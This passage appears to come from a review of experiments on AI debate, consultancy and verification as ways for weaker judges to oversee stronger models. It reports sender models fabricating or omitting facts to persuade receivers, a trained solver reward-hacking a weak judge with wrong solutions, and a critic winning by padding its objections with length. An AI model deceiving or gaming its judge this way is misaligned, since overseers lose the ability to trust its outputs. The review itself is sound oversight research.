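The researcher then read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two kinds of mistake. About 60 percent of the 70B judge's new errors were false refutations. In one debate, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The page mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the oracle should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", and the judge ruled against the honest debater. About 80 percent of the 8B judge's new errors were irrelevant confirmations. In these cases, the judge checked a true but barely relevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the "yes" as support for that debater's answer.

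An extra check can't lower the expected accuracy of a judge who reasons correctly, because she can ignore the result. The judges in these experiments should have ignored many of the oracle's replies. Without queries, the 70B judge was right 312 times and wrong six times, odds of 52 to 1. On average, a reply from the oracle should have reversed the judge's verdict only if it was more than 52 times as likely when the verdict was wrong as when it was right. An oracle that confuses "not mentioned" with "false" can't provide evidence that strong.

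The experiment therefore shows that these judges reasoned badly about checks, but not why. The theory predicts that a judge who ignores errors in her checks will be misled by false refutations. Being swayed by irrelevant confirmations resembles selection neglect, except that here the judge picked the claim. To test either explanation, the researcher would have had to vary the oracle's error rate or warn some of the judges about it. The experiment also can't show whether the threat of a check makes debaters more forthcoming, because the researcher reused the same debates for every budget.

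The figures are rough. Three debates on the same question aren't independent, and if each question counted only once, the 8B judge's increase could easily be due to chance, though the 70B judge's jump after one query probably wouldn't be. The perfect score with 20 queries means little, since a judge that errs 1.9 percent of the time would get all 39 debates right nearly half the time. The debaters were also bad at defending false answers, and when the dishonest side wins only 1.9 percent of debates, checks can correct almost nothing.

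Checks help when nobody is trying to mislead the judge and the results are reliable. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), an overseer had a budget to verify 10, 20 or 30 percent of a model's answers and could withdraw any fabrications it found. Without verification, 75.8 percent of answers were accurate. Checking the longest answers first raised accuracy to between 79.2 and 87.6 percent, depending on the budget. Checking the answers whose wording the model was least certain about raised it to between 81.7 and 90.2 percent. If withdrawing a fabrication counts as a correct response, random checks would have reached only about 78 percent with the smallest budget and 83 percent with the largest. Length was a useful guide because fabricated answers tended to be wordy, but a debater trained to win could learn to keep its fabrications short.

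### Models that pay for checks

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents a game called MixTalk in which the sender knows the receiver's budget. The sender has 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each with a value from 0 to 4, and the receiver must estimate every value. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver gets only two to four checks when there are 12 facts and three to eight when there are 24. The receiver loses points for checking, and some checks give unreliable results.

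The sender gains if the receiver overestimates some facts and estimates others correctly. It pays a fee for each fact it states. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts any of its statements, it loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. Both players know all of this. Five models each played both roles, with 90 rounds per pairing in each version.

Mahmud and colleagues measured behaviour as well as scores, weighting each fact by its importance. Fabrication is the gap between the sender's claims and the truth on checkable facts, and omission is the share of facts the sender leaves out. Scepticism is the share of facts on which the receiver's estimate differs from the sender's claim. Paranoia counts only cases where the claim was true. The table shows how the models did as receivers in the small version.

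| Receiver | Scepticism | Paranoia | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Each score is roughly the receiver's accuracy minus a penalty for its checks. Since all five models were about equally accurate, their ranking depends almost entirely on the size of that penalty. GPT-4.1 mini, the only one that doesn't reason at length before answering, had such a large penalty that it would have scored higher by checking nothing, however inaccurate its guesses. It evidently didn't weigh the penalty for a check against the chance that the result would change its estimate. GPT-5 mini had the smallest penalty but was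 the most inclined to reject claims, and about 39 percent of the claims it rejected were true.

The best receivers were mostly not the best senders. In the small version, Kimi K2 Thinking earned the most as a sender, with a fabrication score of 0.20. In the large version, receivers caught its fabrications more often, and Grok overtook it. GPT-4.1 mini never fabricated and left out about half of the facts, yet it earned more in the small version than Gemini, which fabricated and omitted a great deal.

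To test how much verification matters, Mahmud and colleagues replayed the match with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver under different rules. With no checks and no fee for claims, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When GPT-5 mini automatically saw the true value of every fact Grok stated, Grok nearly stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5 mini's estimates were most accurate under automatic verification and least accurate with no checks.

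This replay tests the difference between cheap talk and hard evidence, because the players stayed the same while the rules changed. The results support the theory, although removing the fee may account for some of the extra false claims. Automatic verification didn't lead to full disclosure, but Milgrom's unravelling argument assumes that disclosure is free, and in MixTalk the sender pays a fee for every fact it states.

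Mahmud and colleagues also tried a remedy that requires no training. For each round of the tournament, they found the receiver that had scored best against the same sender. They recorded how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how many checks they used, then added these figures and a spending cap to Grok's instructions. In the large version, Grok spent 18.7 percent less on checks and its score rose by 6.5 percent, with no loss of accuracy. In the small version, its score rose by only 0.8 percent. The senders' messages came from the original tournament, so no sender could adapt to the change in Grok's checking. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, a persuader who expects fewer checks may offer weaker evidence.

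Newer models can also be too suspicious. *Four Bridges* (2026) studies a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn three others. In 79 games where the warning was honest, agents who voiced doubt entered the deadly room 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who didn't. Claude Opus 5 voiced doubt in 84 percent of cases. This agrees with the prediction that a judge who expects too much deception will fail to use honest evidence, but it doesn't test that prediction, because the researchers observed the doubt rather than creating it.

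### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and AI judges on the same material. It covers ten scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, with ten pairs of statements on each, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. They could not check any claims, and the human judges were told not to look anything up.

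Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. Among 80 others who questioned a single consultant, which defended the true statement half the time, accuracy fell from 51 to 49 percent. The nine-point gap between the final figures could be chance in groups of this size, and the debate group had more room to improve. But people in two further groups also read a debate alone before discussing it with others. When their answers from before the discussion are included, accuracy among all 324 debate readers rose from 48 to 59 percent, with 58 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switching the other way.

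Consultancy raised people's average confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate, while debate raised it by 10 points. This agrees with the prediction that people trust a lone persuader too much, but the researchers didn't measure whether people considered what the consultant had left out. People were still overconfident after debates. Of those who were at least 85 percent confident, a quarter were wrong.

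The models differed widely. The table shows judges with no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, ended up no better than chance. The other models finished well ahead of the people, probably because they knew most of the facts from their training data. A debate can't help a judge much if the judge already knows the answer, so we can learn little from these results about judges who lack the relevant knowledge.

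To create mistaken judges, the researchers also told models to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true (from 91 to 93 percent) and less accurate when it was false (from 13 to 8 percent). Two judges who apply Bayes' rule and agree on what the evidence means should move in the same direction, whatever their priors, but these judges moved apart, though the individual changes were small. Claude may also have been playing a role, since the researchers had instructed it to answer from the assigned perspective. People who began with a false general belief improved from 20 to 44 percent.

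The experiment also provides some evidence on whether several judges can correct each other's mistakes. When the researchers grouped people in threes and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Panels of seven copies of Claude did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but it did not raise accuracy in panels of copies. We would expect this if copies share their errors. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

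### Controversial claims and speaking order

People are harder to correct when they hold strong views on a subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both formats and could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 percent with consultancy. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream beliefs. Their answers changed from correct to wrong in 23 percent of consultancies and 9 percent of debates.

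Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after hearing a single consultant they would have done better by always saying 50 percent. Adding an opponent reduced overconfidence, but the comparison doesn't show why, because debate judges also heard twice as many advisers.

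The consultancy sessions also show that a consultant's arguments can inform a judge who can't check any claims. When the consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75 percent of the time if the consultant was right and 51 percent if it was wrong. Pure cheap talk would have been equally persuasive in both cases. Apparently GPT-4o couldn't argue as well for false claims, although judges who started with the right answer may also have had better reasons to keep it. A consultant trained to win might close the gap between the two rates.

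Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for the same gap on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They asked four models for their own views, then had them debate with a weaker model as judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the views they had stated, which supports the claim that lying is harder. But when another model compared the written arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's stated view as better.

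Carro and colleagues also found that when debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Kovařík and Carey had proposed swapping the speaking order to detect debates that don't track the truth. The judge's bias towards the second speaker suggests that real model judges would often fail that test, although nobody can measure their errors on questions without agreed answers.

### Working out the disagreement together

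Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models collaborate instead of compete. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The two models look for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree. In each of up to five turns, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model then gives the verdict.

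| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Looking for the crux together | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger consultant | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Looking for the crux helped, but a judge who knew which model was usually stronger could have done slightly better by picking that model's answer without reading the discussion. The advantage of looking for the crux over debate was 21 points when GLM-4.6 talked to Kimi K2 Thinking, but four when GPT-4o talked to Claude Sonnet 4. In further runs with the second pair, the advantage was largest for the weakest judges, and debate worked better for stronger ones.

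The protocol resembles cross-examination, which also narrows a dispute to one step, but it doesn't test the theory of cross-examination because the two models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases and the judge rarely had a dispute to settle. In the cases that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, including when both models were wrong. The result fits the simpler prediction that cheap talk is informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest. A judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer would offer no protection if the models shared a reason to mislead it.

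### Debaters trained to win

Nearly all of these debaters were following instructions, whereas the economic models assume persuaders who have worked out what persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer to that assumption by training a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using rewards from a fixed, weaker judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution, as in consultancy. In the other, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded more the less the judge believed the solution.

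Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

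This is the most direct test of whether an opponent protects a judge from a persuader who adapts to her. The opponent did protect her, but the protection depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Gentzkow and Kamenica's results assume that no sender can drown out another, and these runs show what can happen when that assumption fails. The researchers contrast their findings with a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

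An opponent also has to be able to find the flaw. Elasky and colleagues proposed that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. Their results were consistent with this, but one set of comparisons tested the idea only weakly, because the critic and the judge were the same underlying model and differed little in skill.

Experiments on commitment are further from AI debate. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models write recommendation letters and argue in court, and searched for the instructions that worked best for each side. They reproduced the standard theoretical results in simple cases. But they built the sender's commitment into the game, so the experiment can't show whether a trained model would keep to a rule by itself.

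*Information Bargaining* (2025) let the receiver set a rule too, and found that part of the sender's advantage comes from moving first. Only two of the five models tested agreed closely enough with known results to qualify for this part of the study. Selecting models that already behave as the theory predicts makes their later agreement with it weaker evidence.

### What the experiments have not varied

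None of these experiments varied only the number of checks with debaters who were trained to win and knew the number. The 2026 experiment with fictional continents varied the number but kept the debates fixed. MixTalk's senders knew the budget, but the game's variants also differed in the cost and reliability of checks and in what the players wanted, so nobody can isolate the budget's effect.

Nobody compared ways of choosing which claim to check, either. In the ten-claims example, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the claims were picked at random, by the debater or by the opponent. An experimenter could test all three methods on the same set of long answers with planted errors. Telling only half of the judges how the claims were picked would also measure selection neglect.

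The effect of the cost of checking is also untested. Lukyanov and Safaryan predict that once this cost falls far enough, the judge will check less, because the persuader will offer better evidence. An experimenter would have to retrain the debaters at each cost to test this prediction. Testing whether a fixed checking rate deters lying, as it does in the inspection game, would require training some debaters against judges with a fixed rate and others against judges who decide case by case.
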